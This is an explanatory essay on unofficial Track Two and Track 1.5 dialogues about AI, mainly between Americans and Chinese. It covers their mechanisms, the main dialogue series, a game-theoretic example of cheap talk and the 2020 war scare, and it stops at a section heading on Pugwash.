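# How Track Two dialogues on AI are expected to produce international cooperation

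## What Track Two dialogues are and which of them discuss AI

Track Two dialogues are unofficial meetings at which scholars, scientists, former officials and company staff from different countries discuss problems between their governments. Participants do not speak for a state and cannot commit one to anything. Organisers have held such meetings since the mid-twentieth century, on subjects including nuclear arms, border disputes and regional security. Since about 2019 they have also held them on artificial intelligence (AI), mostly between Americans and Chinese. The two governments have had less official contact on AI. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that they last held a dialogue on it in May 2024 and agreed to start a new one only in May 2026.

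Supporters hope that these unofficial meetings make cooperation between states more likely, but they are often vague about how. Christian Ruhl of Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors and has made or advised on grants to several of these dialogues, finds public discussion of their value "often extremely fuzzy". He complains that people use phrases such as "building trust" without explaining how trust between delegates changes what a state does.

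### Track One, Track 1.5 and Track Two

Joseph Montville, an American diplomat, introduced the term Track Two in 1981 for unofficial efforts to settle differences, and called official diplomacy between governments Track One. In *Track Two Diplomacy* (2006), Montville quotes his 1981 description of Track Two as "unofficial, non-structured interaction". It was open-minded and often altruistic, and it assumed that people on both sides of a conflict can respond to good will and reason. By 1987 he defined it more soberly, as a process that helps leaders by exploring possible solutions out of public view and without formal bargaining. He insisted that it was no substitute for official relations.

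The 1987 version fits the AI dialogues better than the first. R. David Edelman, a former US official, takes part in the dialogue between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing. In the Brookings podcast episode *From Geneva* (2026), he says that those talks rest on mutual interest because the two governments do not trust each other on AI or much else.

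Peter Jones, a Canadian scholar with decades of Track Two work in the Middle East and South Asia, wrote about the definition a generation after Montville. In *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, Jones (2015) doubts that one formula can cover every case, because participants range from people wholly outside official life to serving officials "acting in their private capacity". He relies more on features that most dialogues share. In the magazine Canadian Government Executive, he describes small, informal "problem solving workshops" between people from the various sides of a conflict, often with an impartial third party to guide the discussion. In his book, he also allows participants to have close contacts in government, as long as the others understand them to be speaking for themselves. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, adopt this condition for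 AI. Jones regrets that the practice came to be called "diplomacy", since only people who represent a state are diplomats.

Track 1.5 dialogues are unofficial meetings in which some serving officials take part, usually in a personal capacity. Some scholars extend the term to meetings where non-officials follow something close to instructions from their governments.

The reason for leaving officials out goes back to John Burton, a former Australian diplomat who ran some of the earliest workshops in the 1960s. According to Jones in CIPS's *Track Two Diplomacy at Sixty*, Burton thought officials would only defend fixed positions. He wanted "influentials", people close to power who knew official policy, could think beyond it, and had the connections to take new ideas home. Those connections make the boundary between the tracks hard to maintain.

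### Why the line between the tracks blurs

Ruhl interviewed organisers, participants and policymakers, and found that both sides in a Track Two dialogue tend to have an unspoken agreement to brief their own officials, even when no official attended. Founders Pledge quotes one participant in a US–China series on AI who assumed that every meeting included "somebody whose job it is to collect information on us". The participant did not mind, reasoning that a report through intelligence channels would reach the Chinese government faster than any other message. Ruhl concludes that a Track Two dialogue may have to be Track 1.5 in practice to have any effect.

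Chinese participants normally attend with official permission, and Guest and colleagues expect them on average to have stronger government connections than the Americans, because the Chinese state has more influence over universities and companies. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), the Chinese host of the dialogue with Brookings, also does research commissioned by the foreign, science and finance ministries, according to its *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An American listener therefore cannot easily tell a Chinese scholar's own opinion from a cleared position, and the scholar may have less freedom to speak. However, a remark made to that scholar can reach a ministry more directly.

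The American participants also usually have ties to government. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former Director of National Intelligence, led the US delegation in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025), where the list of delegates gives his position as visiting professor.

Governments nonetheless keep some public distance from Track Two dialogues. US citizens who try, without authority, to influence a foreign government in a dispute with the United States can be fined or imprisoned for up to three years under the Logan Act of 1799. Shultz, in *Foreword for Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, recalls worrying as Secretary of State that unofficial initiatives would confuse other countries about the US position. More than once he had his department tell a foreign government that the United States did not endorse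 such an initiative. Edelman thinks the distance is useful because former officials and scholars can try out ideas while governments keep "total deniability".

### How a meeting runs

The conveners are usually one think tank, university or association from each country. Together they choose the delegates, set the agenda and raise the money. Ruhl estimates that a session usually costs $100,000 to $300,000, which covers flights, hotels, meals, background papers, and briefings before and after. Founders Pledge, for instance, made or advised on a $100,000 grant for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. Either side may suspect that the funding is part of an influence campaign, so Ruhl would ideally have funders from neutral countries.

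Guest and colleagues also recommend meeting on neutral ground, such as Singapore or Switzerland. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reported that one US–China series met in Thailand in May 2024, at about the same time as the official talks in Geneva. Other dialogues meet in Beijing.

Most organisers apply the Chatham House rule or something like it, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Some also keep the guest list secret. That makes it easier for certain people to come but makes the result somewhat less credible, and Guest and colleagues suggest publishing only some of the names as a compromise. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy who attended several AI discussions in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, says in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026)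 that privacy also lets people be frank about sensitive matters, because they feel no need to reach a consensus that would later become public.

During the sessions, a facilitator watches for participants who misunderstand each other and supplies facts that some may lack, such as recent findings about how AI systems behave. If the main group gets stuck, the facilitator can split it into smaller ones. Ruhl's interviewees told him that Chinese delegates often read out prepared statements in the formal sessions but speak more openly over dinner or at the bar, which is why organisers spend money on hotels and have a low opinion of video calls. These are the impressions of people who organise and attend such meetings and have an interest in the format, but their accounts are strikingly similar.

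A single meeting rarely achieves much. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, says progress over seven years of talks with Tsinghua has been "very jagged": several rounds seem to achieve nothing, and then one achieves much more than the one before.

Some dialogues end with a public text. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of leading computer scientists, publishes joint statements, and the digital economy dialogue publishes recommendations with the delegates' names. Others produce only notes and private briefings. Outsiders can check a published text, but delegates must be able to defend every sentence of it at home.

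### Four links from the meeting room to cooperation

For an unofficial meeting to lead to cooperation between states, four things have to happen in turn.

1. Something changes in the room. A participant learns a fact or gives up a belief, or the two delegations work out a proposal.
2. The change reaches people who make decisions. Practitioners call this step transfer.
3. A government changes its position.
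4. The other government changes its position too, and the two cooperate.

A chain of this kind, stated in advance, is called a theory of change. Jones complains in his article for CIPS that many practitioners never write one down and "trust their gut", so nobody can measure afterwards whether a dialogue did what its organisers wanted. Ruhl sets out seven overlapping theories of change for Track Two, and the links in the chain differ between them.

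One aim of a Track Two dialogue can be to correct a government's false belief about a rival. Participants learn new information at the meeting and brief their government, where intelligence analysts can compare it with other evidence such as satellite images. The government then lowers its estimate of the threat and perhaps drops a countermeasure. Its rival, now facing less of a threat, may do the same. This process doesn't require a signed agreement, which also makes it very hard to observe.

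A lasting community of experts works more slowly because its influence depends on the roles its members later take. Delegates who have come to share a view of the dangers go on to advise ministers or take government posts, and years may pass before any of them can act on that view.

When the delegates try to solve a narrow technical problem, they produce a written definition, verification method or draft clause. Ruhl calls such work "diplomatic subsidy" because outside experts do a job for which overstretched officials lack the time or the knowledge. These results are easier to pass on to governments, since a negotiator can use the text directly. But unlike a calmer attitude, which one government can adopt on its own, a joint measure has no effect until both governments adopt it.

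Ruhl has the most confidence in a fourth aim, alerting governments to a danger they have not yet noticed. Delegates take the same warning home to both governments at once, so neither has to wait for the other to act first. He also sees value in dialogues that only maintain contact until a more willing administration takes office, in which case the third link may not happen until after an election.

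Sometimes officials use a Track Two dialogue to float a trial balloon, a proposal they test unofficially before committing themselves. China broke off direct military talks with the United States in 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Sarah Beran, then the senior China official on the US National Security Council, told KPBS that "we floated some ideas in Track Two dialogues" about how the talks might resume, at what level and on which topics. American officials then took the matter back to formal channels, and the two presidents agreed in 2023 to restart the talks. In such cases the response reaches the government with little difficulty, because an official is already waiting for it.

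In other cases, any of the four links can fail, and the chance of cooperation is the product of their probabilities. If, for illustration, each link held half the time once the one before it had held, one dialogue in sixteen would end in cooperation. Ruhl responds that dialogues are cheap, with a session costing no more than ordinary domestic policy advocacy, and that they reach officials in two countries more directly. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in a dialogue on economics and AI at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, is less enthusiastic. He told KPBS that Track Two talks can buy time and lay the groundwork, but that they need some government support on both sides and cannot make up for a lack of leadership.

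### The main dialogues on AI

The table below lists six dialogues. Five are between Americans and Chinese, one of which also includes scientists from other countries, and the sixth is between Chinese and Europeans. *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review by the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, covers several of them. The main account of the Asia Society's Track 1.5 dialogue comes from Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper.

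| Dialogue and conveners | Start and rounds | Participants | Subject | Stated aim | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings–Tsinghua: Brookings Institution and CISS | 2019 | Former officials and independent experts | AI and national security | Offer governments new ideas; lower the risk of unintended conflict | Brookings |
| IDAIS: senior computer scientists, under the umbrella of the research organisation FAR.AI | 2023 | Scientists from China, the United States, Canada and elsewhere | Extreme risks from advanced AI | Agree on red lines and safety measures | Concordia AI |
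| INHR–CACDA: the non-governmental organisation INHR and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association | Before May 2024 | Experts with close government ties, some of them former officials | Military AI; also AI and biology | Inform the other side and officials at home | Founders Pledge |
| Digital economy: National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and China-U.S. Green Fund | Eighth round in October 2025 | Former officials, academics, think tanks, industry | Semiconductors, AI, 5G and 6G | Recommend policies to both governments | National Committee on U.S.-China Relations |
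| Asia Society Track 1.5: Asia Society and the Chinese Communist Party's International Department | 2023; third round in August 2026 | About 40 people, including serving Chinese officials | US–China relations, with AI as one item | Practical cooperation and strategic stability | Global Times |
| China–Europe: CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue | Four rounds, 2024–2025 | Think tanks, international organisations, companies, academics | AI and international security | Understand the risks; find ways to prevent escalation | Center for International Security and Strategy |

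Of these, the digital economy dialogue has the fullest public record. Eight Americans and about twice as many Chinese delegates met in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025. They spoke off the record and then published a consensus agreement. On AI, they began with vocabulary. The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", so American and Chinese officials who call for "AI safety" may mean different things. The delegates thought the two countries could realistically make their methods of testing AI models interoperable in the near term, but they considered uniform standards less realistic.

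They went further in their recommendations, asking the two governments to agree not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure. They also asked for a separate high-level dialogue between leading laboratories and safety experts on "loss of control", where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Finally, they called for official talks on AI safety and security, with Track Two dialogues becoming Track 1.5 and then Track One.

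About seven months later, Trump and Xi did agree to start an official dialogue on AI. The consensus agreement shows that the delegates could agree on a text, and perhaps that the talks changed their thinking, but there is no public evidence that anyone in Washington or Beijing acted on their advice. Other people were also urging the same step. No one on the American side came from a company that builds leading AI models, and the delegates recommended bringing such companies in.

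The Asia Society's Track 1.5 dialogue is much closer to those in power. Its Chinese host is a department of the ruling party, and officials from Chinese government departments and local governments took part in Beijing on 25 August 2026. The day before, Wang Huning, one of China's most senior leaders, received the American delegates. This access makes the transfer of ideas to the Chinese government almost automatic, but it is less clear what ideas about AI there were to transfer. AI shared the agenda with trade and political trust, and the Global Times account contains general appeals to cooperate and no specific proposal. The dialogue also meets infrequently, with more than two years between the second round, in June 2024, and the third.

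Outside the US–China relationship, CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva, brought Chinese and European experts together four times in 2024 and 2025. The experts first sorted the risks into types, then worked through scenarios, including one in which a military AI system misidentifies a civilian ship. By the end they were discussing confidence-building measures, which are limited steps that reduce suspicion between states, such as exchanging information about incidents. They also recommended inviting representatives of defence and foreign policy institutions to future meetings as observers, which would bring the dialogue close to Track 1.5. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, opened another multinational channel in April 2024 with its AI-Bio Forum on AI and biological security.

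The total number of such dialogues is uncertain. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* notes that the number between the United States and China has risen, but gives no figure. Any count would miss confidential meetings and might miss broader dialogues that discuss AI only in passing. A total would also overstate the number of separate routes into government, because the same people take part in several dialogues. For example, Xiao Qian of CISS was in the Chinese delegation to the digital economy dialogue in October 2025 and appeared on stage in Geneva in the summer of 2026 as Edelman's Chinese counterpart in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue.

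## Correcting false beliefs about a rival

Supporters often credit Track Two dialogues with correcting misperceptions between rival states. The claim depends on the security dilemma, a problem the political scientist John Herz named in 1950. A state that feels insecure takes steps to protect itself, such as enlarging its army. Its rival cannot be sure these steps are defensive, so it takes steps of its own, which seem to confirm the first state's fears. Both end up less safe, even if neither intended to attack.

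Ruhl, writing for Founders Pledge, thinks AI is especially prone to this kind of spiral. Satellites can photograph a data centre but not the software inside it, so a government may easily overestimate what its rival can do. He cites the engineer Missy Cummings, who warns that exaggerated claims about AI could lead other countries to spend heavily on trying to copy something that may not be achievable. Safety work is also hard to tell from the pursuit of an advantage. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, may make the model safer but also makes it more useful. A government's AI safety programme could therefore alarm a rival, as American biodefence research alarmed the Soviet Union.

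If fears like these come from false beliefs, accurate information should reduce them, and supporters expect Track Two dialogues to provide it. The argument has four premises and fails if any of them is false.

### The premises

*The rivalry rests partly on error.* The United States and China certainly misread each other. Amanda Kerrigan, Lydia Grek and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, whom Ruhl quotes, found officials in both countries frustrated that the other side had missed a message they thought was clear. The officials then attributed the other side's bad response to hostility. Ruhl also notes that Chinese participants sometimes overestimate how much the White House controls the rest of the US government and the press. That belief would lead them to mistake a senator's speech for presidential policy.

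But part of the rivalry rests on accurate beliefs. Beran told KPBS that both sides fear chokepoints and being held back, which makes AI one of the hardest subjects to discuss. Washington restricts exports of advanced chips to China, so a Chinese official has good reason to expect more restrictions, and a frank conversation with Americans might only make him more certain.

*The dialogue carries true information.* Delegates can pass on only what they know, and they may know little about military questions, though they have sometimes known more than officials did. Ruhl cites the historian Matthew Evangelista's finding that Soviet moderates relied on foreign contacts for basic figures on the military balance because their own government kept them secret. Delegates also reveal things unintentionally. A visitor can notice who speaks first, who defers to whom, and whether the other delegation listens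 to its own safety researchers. Leo Szilard, a physicist who attended the Pugwash conferences of Cold War scientists, valued informal talks in which a person could answer with a frown or a smile.

*The listener can tell that the information is true.* This is the hardest premise to satisfy, and the example below is mainly about it.

*The listener's government acts on what it has learned.* Someone has to brief officials, and the officials have to care. Ruhl points out that a state's "mistrust" is shorthand for thousands of judgements across a large bureaucracy, and a dialogue can affect only some of them. A government may also believe everything it hears and still decide that it is better off racing ahead.

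Accurate information can also increase suspicion. Ruhl accepts that delegates may discover that their counterparts really are dishonest or would build a dangerous technology without regard for safety. That is worth knowing, as he says, but it would make cooperation less likely.

### A worked example

In this illustration, two states are developing a powerful technology, and each must either restrain itself or race. The table uses invented numbers to show the value of each outcome to one state, and the same values apply to the other.

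| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **State races** | 3 | 2 |

Mutual restraint is the best outcome for both states. The worst outcome for either is to hold back while the other races. Let *p* be a state's estimate of the probability that its rival will restrain itself. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as racing only if 4*p* is at least 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be at least 2/3.

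Suppose the state starts with *p* = 1/2. It will race even though it would prefer mutual restraint, and its rival may be racing for the same reason, which is a simple case of the security dilemma.

Now the two states hold a Track Two dialogue, and the rival's delegates say that their country intends to restrain itself. A sincere rival, one that really will restrain itself, would have its delegates say this with probability 0.9. An insincere rival would do so with probability 0.8, because it also wants the state to relax. By Bayes' rule, the new estimate is

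(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53.

That is still well short of 2/3, so the state races as before.

Suppose instead that the rival lets foreign experts inspect a data centre. A sincere rival agrees to this with probability 0.6, since it has secrets to protect too, and an insincere one with probability 0.2. If the inspection goes ahead, the estimate rises to

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75,

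and the state restrains itself. If the rival refuses, the estimate falls to 1/3. It would fall just as far if the delegates in the dialogue had failed to offer their promise, because a sincere rival's delegates stay silent with probability 0.1 and an insincere rival's with probability 0.2. A promise that nearly every rival would make tells the state little when it hears it, and much more when it does not.

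The effect of evidence depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. Evidence can raise an estimate from 1/2 to 2/3 only if a sincere rival is at least twice as likely as an insincere one to produce it. For the verbal promise, the ratio is only 1.125, which is enough to reach 2/3 if a state already put *p* at 0.64. A weak reassurance can therefore persuade a government that is nearly convinced, but it does very little for a suspicious one.

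This assumes that the state prefers mutual restraint to racing alone. If the payoff from racing alone is 5 instead of 3, the expected payoff from racing is 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for any value of *p*. The state will then race even if it is certain that its rival will show restraint. Someone who thinks the leader in AI will gain a lasting advantage believes the payoffs are like this, and has no reason to expect much from better information. Much of the disagreement about this mechanism is about whether the payoff from racing alone is closer to 3 or to 5.

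In the example, the rival's choice is already settled. In reality, the rival is making the same calculation, so both governments have to be convinced at about the same time.

### Cheap talk

Economists use "cheap talk" for statements that require no sacrifice and commit nobody to anything. Almost everything people say in a Track Two dialogue fits this description. The objection to relying on such talk is that a dishonest state has as much reason to offer reassurance as an honest one. In the table, a state that races gets 3 if its rival holds back and only 2 if its rival races too, so it gains if a false promise of restraint persuades its rival to hold back.

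Ruhl replies that participants do not have to take anyone's word. They can ask their counterparts how they know a claim is true, and the answer may reveal a way to check it. If a delegate denies that his country has a very large AI project, intelligence analysts can compare the denial with what they know of its chip supplies. Ruhl also suggests comparing what people say in different dialogues. In the worked example, six independent promises would move the estimate past 2/3. But six delegates who repeat a position approved by one ministry provide no more evidence than one delegate. Ruhl describes coordination between dialogues as "ad-hoc and highly limited", so few people can tell independent promises from a repeated official position.

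The unofficial talks between the United States and China on nuclear weapons are a good test of whether dialogue corrects false beliefs about a rival, because outsiders can compare some of what the delegates said with estimates of China's arsenal. The US government began sponsoring the talks in 2004 because it knew little about the nuclear side of the relationship and American and Chinese officials were not discussing it, according to Pacific Forum (2024), the research institute in Honolulu that has helped to run them. CGSR, a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, puts the Defense Department's spending on the talks at about $5 million over 15 years, which suggests that the department thought it was learning something. It stopped paying in 2019, as Chinese participation declined and Americans grew frustrated that China would not agree to an official dialogue.

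The talks resumed in March 2024, when about six Americans met a group of Chinese scholars, analysts and former military officers for two days in Shanghai. Dawn's *US, China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years, eyeing Taiwan* (2024), a Reuters report, gives the American delegates' account. The Americans asked whether China might use or threaten to use nuclear weapons if it were losing a war over Taiwan. The Chinese delegates replied that they were sure China would win without using them. They also said that China still held to its policy of never using nuclear weapons first and had no interest in matching the American arsenal.

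These statements were reassuring, but the first avoided the question. The Americans had asked what China would do if it were losing, and the Chinese delegates answered that it would not lose. The Pentagon had said a few months earlier that China would consider using nuclear weapons if defeat in Taiwan threatened Communist Party rule. It also estimated that the Chinese arsenal had grown by more than 20 per cent between 2021 and 2023, to about 500 warheads, and would probably exceed 1,000 by 2030. William Alberque of the Stimson Center, who did not attend, thought the expanded arsenal was larger than a policy of minimal deterrence and no first use required. The Chinese delegates declined to discuss details of the build-up that might have allowed the Americans to judge between the two views.

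Lyle Morris, an American delegate, recalled a more useful remark from a Chinese participant, who cited studies showing that China's nuclear weapons were still vulnerable to an American first strike. If Chinese planners believe this, they could be building more weapons without any plan to use them first. This explanation serves China's interests, so the remark doesn't prove what China intends. But it gives American analysts a specific claim to test, for instance by checking whether the new weapons are of kinds that would survive an attack.

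A State Department spokesperson told Reuters that such talks could be "beneficial" but could not replace formal negotiations, because knowledge of these subjects is "highly compartmentalised" inside the Chinese government. A delegate may therefore be honest and still be wrong about his country's plans. David Santoro, the American organiser, said the US government would receive a report that would remain private, so outsiders cannot tell whether it changed an official estimate.

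### Disinformation and intelligence collection

Participants may also lie. Ruhl mentions the danger that a delegation will exaggerate its country's military capabilities, which could speed up the race that the organisers hope to slow. Governments have manipulated unofficial contacts before. During the Cold War, the Soviet KGB and the East German Stasi funded parts of the Western peace movement and placed agents in it.

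He suggests practical remedies. Organisers can warn participants beforehand that some of their counterparts have more than one job, ask for evidence when someone makes a claim about capabilities, and question participants afterwards about what they now believe and why. When organisers brief officials, they can say which claims came without evidence. This would work well if organisers were sceptical, but they have some reason not to be too sceptical, because they need the other side to come back next year and funders to think the meeting went well.

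Another worry is that participants may use the dialogues to collect intelligence. A former US policymaker told Ruhl that some dialogues were "stacked with collectors" from China's Ministry of State Security and other agencies. Ruhl sees some benefit in this, because the collectors' reports can also reassure Beijing, and an agency may believe its own officer more readily than an American. He would still keep some topics off the agenda, so that nobody reveals knowledge that could help the other side build something dangerous.

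He also tries to explain why participants care about privacy when they all expect someone to report on them. He says the formal sessions are easy to monitor, so delegates there must be heard stating the official position. Conversations over dinner are harder to overhear, and each listener can choose what to pass on.

Some Americans are open about wanting intelligence from contacts with China. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, who values talks on AI because they give the United States "visibility into where China is going". Without them, she says, Americans would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". She was speaking about official talks, but the motive is the same in unofficial ones. A Chinese expert who reads her remarks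 will probably be more careful about discussing problems with Chinese AI systems, even though many organisers want the two sides to discuss shared safety problems. Intelligence collection may help information reach a government, but it may also lead experts to share less.

### Trust in people and confidence in information

Organisers often say that their meetings build trust. This can mean believing that a counterpart is honest and means no harm. It can also mean having confidence in a piece of information, which may come from checking it and does not require anyone to like or trust the speaker.

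Those who emphasise personal trust often appeal to intergroup contact theory, the idea from social psychology that contact between members of different groups reduces prejudice. It grew out of research on race relations, including studies that assigned black and white students to the same dormitory rooms and then surveyed their attitudes. Ruhl reports a 2006 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many earlier studies, which found that people with more contact tended to be less prejudiced (mean correlation *r* = −0.215). The relationship is modest, as differences in contact account for less than 5 per cent of the variation in prejudice.

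Ruhl doubts some of the original studies' measures of prejudice, although he notes that studies with better measures tended to find larger effects. His main doubt is whether the result applies to states. Prejudice may have little to do with a dispute over chips or Taiwan, where interests really conflict. Even if 20 delegates come home with warmer feelings, it is unclear how those would spread to a government or a nation. He therefore does not rely on the theory, although it is popular with organisers and funders. People who agree to attend these meetings are also unlikely to be the most hostile members of their societies, so they may have less prejudice to reduce.

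Personal trust could still matter by making information more believable. In the worked example, an insincere rival's delegates offered false reassurance with probability 0.8. Suppose the listener has known the speaker for ten years, and the speaker would rather stay silent than mislead a colleague, so the probability falls to 0.4. The same reassurance now raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.69, just enough for restraint. This is a better argument for repeated meetings of the same people than any general claim about friendship. It works only if the speaker knows what his government intends, and a government that wants to deceive can withhold its plans from its most honest scholars.

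### The war scare of 2020

Ruhl gives one case in which Track Two dialogues may have helped to correct a dangerous belief. In 2020, some people in China's military apparently feared that the United States would attack in the South China Sea before the November presidential election. An unnamed former US policymaker who worked in the Defense Department at the time told Ruhl that the Chinese "sent signals through some of our track 2 dialogues" and Track 1.5 dialogues. The warning reached the department's leaders, who called their Chinese counterparts to say that no attack was coming.

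There is good evidence that Chinese participants expressed the fear in at least one Track Two dialogue. *Avoiding a Taiwan Crisis* (Daniels, 2020) summarises two meetings of a group from mainland China, Taiwan and the United States. In October 2020 the mainland participants expressed "serious anxieties" that the Trump administration might provoke a conflict to improve the president's chances of re-election. The Americans argued strongly that a war would not help him. Daniels published her summary in December 2020, nine months before the Pentagon's calls to China became a public controversy, so she was not taking sides in it.

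General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, later gave the Senate a timeline of the period. It includes an entry for August 2020, quoted in The Washington Times (2021), that "multiple PRC scholars expressed alarm" that the administration would start a conflict to win the election. The entry gives no location, but an unofficial dialogue would be a likely place, and the date fits the former policymaker's account.

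It is less clear that the dialogues alerted the Pentagon. Axios' *Mark Milley's crisis*, based on three unnamed sources, reports that senior officials became worried in mid-October because intelligence reports showed that China's own intelligence services had warned of a possible surprise attack. Mark Esper, the Secretary of Defense, had his policy office send a reassuring message and postponed a military exercise in Asia until after the election. Milley then called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, on 30 October. Axios does not mention Track Two, but both accounts could be true, since an intelligence report may well include what a Chinese scholar told an American at a conference.

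The Pentagon had other ways of finding out. According to Milley's timeline, PLA officials raised the same fear in September, and Chinese state media soon afterwards speculated about an "October surprise". Official channels were also open. The US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2021) lists seven calls between senior defence officials of the two countries in 2020. The two militaries also held a video meeting on crisis communication days before the election, according to the South China Morning Post. Daniels' group seems not to have known how much contact there was, because her summary describes communication between the two governments as halted.

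One unnamed person is therefore the only source for the claim that matters most for Track Two, that Chinese officials used the dialogues to send their warning and that it reached the Pentagon's leaders that way. Daniels and Milley's timeline make the claim plausible. But even if it is true, the Pentagon would probably have learned of the fear anyway, perhaps weeks later.

Several members of the Trump administration deny that China had any fear to correct. John Ratcliffe, then Director of National Intelligence, told Fox News that no intelligence justified Milley's call. People close to Mike Pompeo and Robert O'Brien, then Secretary of State and National Security Adviser, told The Washington Times that neither man had heard of such intelligence. A former State Department official suggested that China regularly spreads talk of American attacks as propaganda to influence people like Milley.

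On the other side, Axios' *Milley says top Trump officials knew of calls to Chinese counterpart* (2021) reported that Milley testified to the Senate that "concerning intelligence" had prompted his calls. A Chinese military source told the South China Morning Post that the PLA had worried about American attempts to goad it into retaliating. According to Mediaite's *Pentagon Report Says China Feared U.S. Would Start War*, the Defense Department's own report to Congress accepted that the fear was real. The sceptics' best evidence is that the usual signs of a military preparing for war were missing. That would count against a PLA mobilisation, but Chinese officials and scholars could have been anxious without one.

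Some of the alarm may nevertheless have been for show. If it was, the dialogues carried disinformation, and China got the United States to postpone an exercise. Esper did not need to know whether the alarm was real before acting. In the worked example, the state needs high confidence because it loses so much if it restrains itself alone. A phone call and a few weeks' delay did the United States very little harm, so offering reassurance made sense even if there was only a modest chance that the fear was genuine. Unverified information from a Track Two dialogue is most useful for low-stakes, reversible decisions like this one. A decision to slow down AI development would need much stronger evidence.

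It is also unclear what calmed the Chinese side. When Daniels' group met again in December, nobody mentioned a deliberate American provocation. By then the two militaries had held their crisis talks, but the election was also over, which removed the supposed motive for an attack. The American delegates had argued against the rumour in October, but they had no authority to make promises, as Milley did. He also reportedly reminded Li that they had known each other for five years. Personal trust may well have helped in 2020, but the best-documented example is between two serving generals who spoke through an official channel.

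### Back channels in a future crisis

Ruhl expects unofficial contacts to be more valuable when official channels fail, as military channels did in 2022. Participants could pass messages at a scheduled meeting or call people whose numbers they already have. In his AI example, an intelligence agency sees a rival gathering a great deal of computing power and concludes that the rival is about to train a transformative AI system. Scientists who know their counterparts from a dialogue ask them whether this is true. If the counterparts say the training run may be unsafe, the worried government can warn other countries and press for a delay.

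A scientist contacted through a back channel about a rumoured secret project may know nothing about it. If he does know, sharing the information would help a foreign government put pressure on his own, and might be illegal. He is more likely to help if the rumour is false and his government wants it denied, but a government that wanted to hide a real project would also have him deny it. The back channel could therefore arrange an inspection or an official call more reliably than it could establish whether the rumour is true.

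### What participants said in 2026

Sacks told KPBS in the autumn of 2026 that in current dialogues she kept hearing "a sense of shared vulnerability and shared precarity created by AI". Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who takes part in dialogues on military AI, also told KPBS that Chinese participants see their country as the underdog, but had begun to admit that it was behind in some areas and to argue that the subject was too important not to discuss.

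An admission of weakness, often more believable than a boast, is less so here because a country that wanted its rival to slow down would also have reason to say it was behind. Neither Sacks nor Shanahan named a false belief that a dialogue had corrected or an official whose mind it had changed. They described a change of mood among people who had chosen to attend. Washington still tended to worry about cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and Beijing about the stability of its regime and its dependence on foreign hardware.

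Kennedy described a more limited benefit. He said the talks give each side "a sort of road map" of the other's views and likely reactions, including its red lines. One theme of CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), a podcast with Chinese Track Two participants, was similarly that dialogue can make policy more predictable while the two countries compete. Predictability is easier to achieve than trust. A government that knows which steps its rival would treat as a provocation can avoid taking one by accident, even if the rival is as hostile as it believes. It can also use this knowledge to apply pressure where it would hurt the rival most, so the benefit depends on what the government wants.

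Some participants told KPBS that the Trump administration paid less attention to the dialogues than earlier administrations had. If so, American delegates may be learning a lot about China that few officials have asked them about.

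## Building a shared community of experts

Officials who show no interest when a delegate returns from a dialogue may seek the delegate's advice later, when an accident or a change of government gives them a reason to ask. If the experts advising Washington and Beijing have by then spent years debating one another and have come to see a danger in the same way, the two governments may receive similar advice. Political scientists call such a group of experts an epistemic community.

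### What makes a group an epistemic community

Peter Haas, an American political scientist, gave the standard definition in 1992. He described a network of professionals with recognised expertise, from one country or several, who share four things:

1. values that give them a reason to act, such as a wish to prevent nuclear war;
2. beliefs about causes, for instance that a certain weapon makes war more likely;
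3. standards for judging evidence, which let them settle disagreements among themselves;
4. a policy aim to which they apply their knowledge.

An interest group can share values and a policy aim without sharing causal beliefs or standards for judging evidence. Haas thought that an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if evidence turned against its causal beliefs, while an interest group would go on lobbying. Delegates may also become friends over ten years of dinners without becoming an epistemic community. If they still disagree about whether advanced AI is dangerous, they will give their governments conflicting advice.

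Such a community can produce cooperation only if its members first agree on what the problem is. They then need access to their own governments, as advisers, officials or informal contacts of ministers. Finally, their advice must be compatible, so that when one government acts on it, the result suits the other.

In Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, Ruhl argues that a delegate who understands both AI policy and relations with China is likely to have good access to Western policymakers, because few people in Western governments understand AI policy and fewer still understand both. The two sides can also make up for each other's weaknesses. At times in the Cold War, American scientists knew the dangers of a weapon in detail but had little influence on policy, while their Soviet colleagues knew less but had better access to policymakers.

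### Pugwash and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

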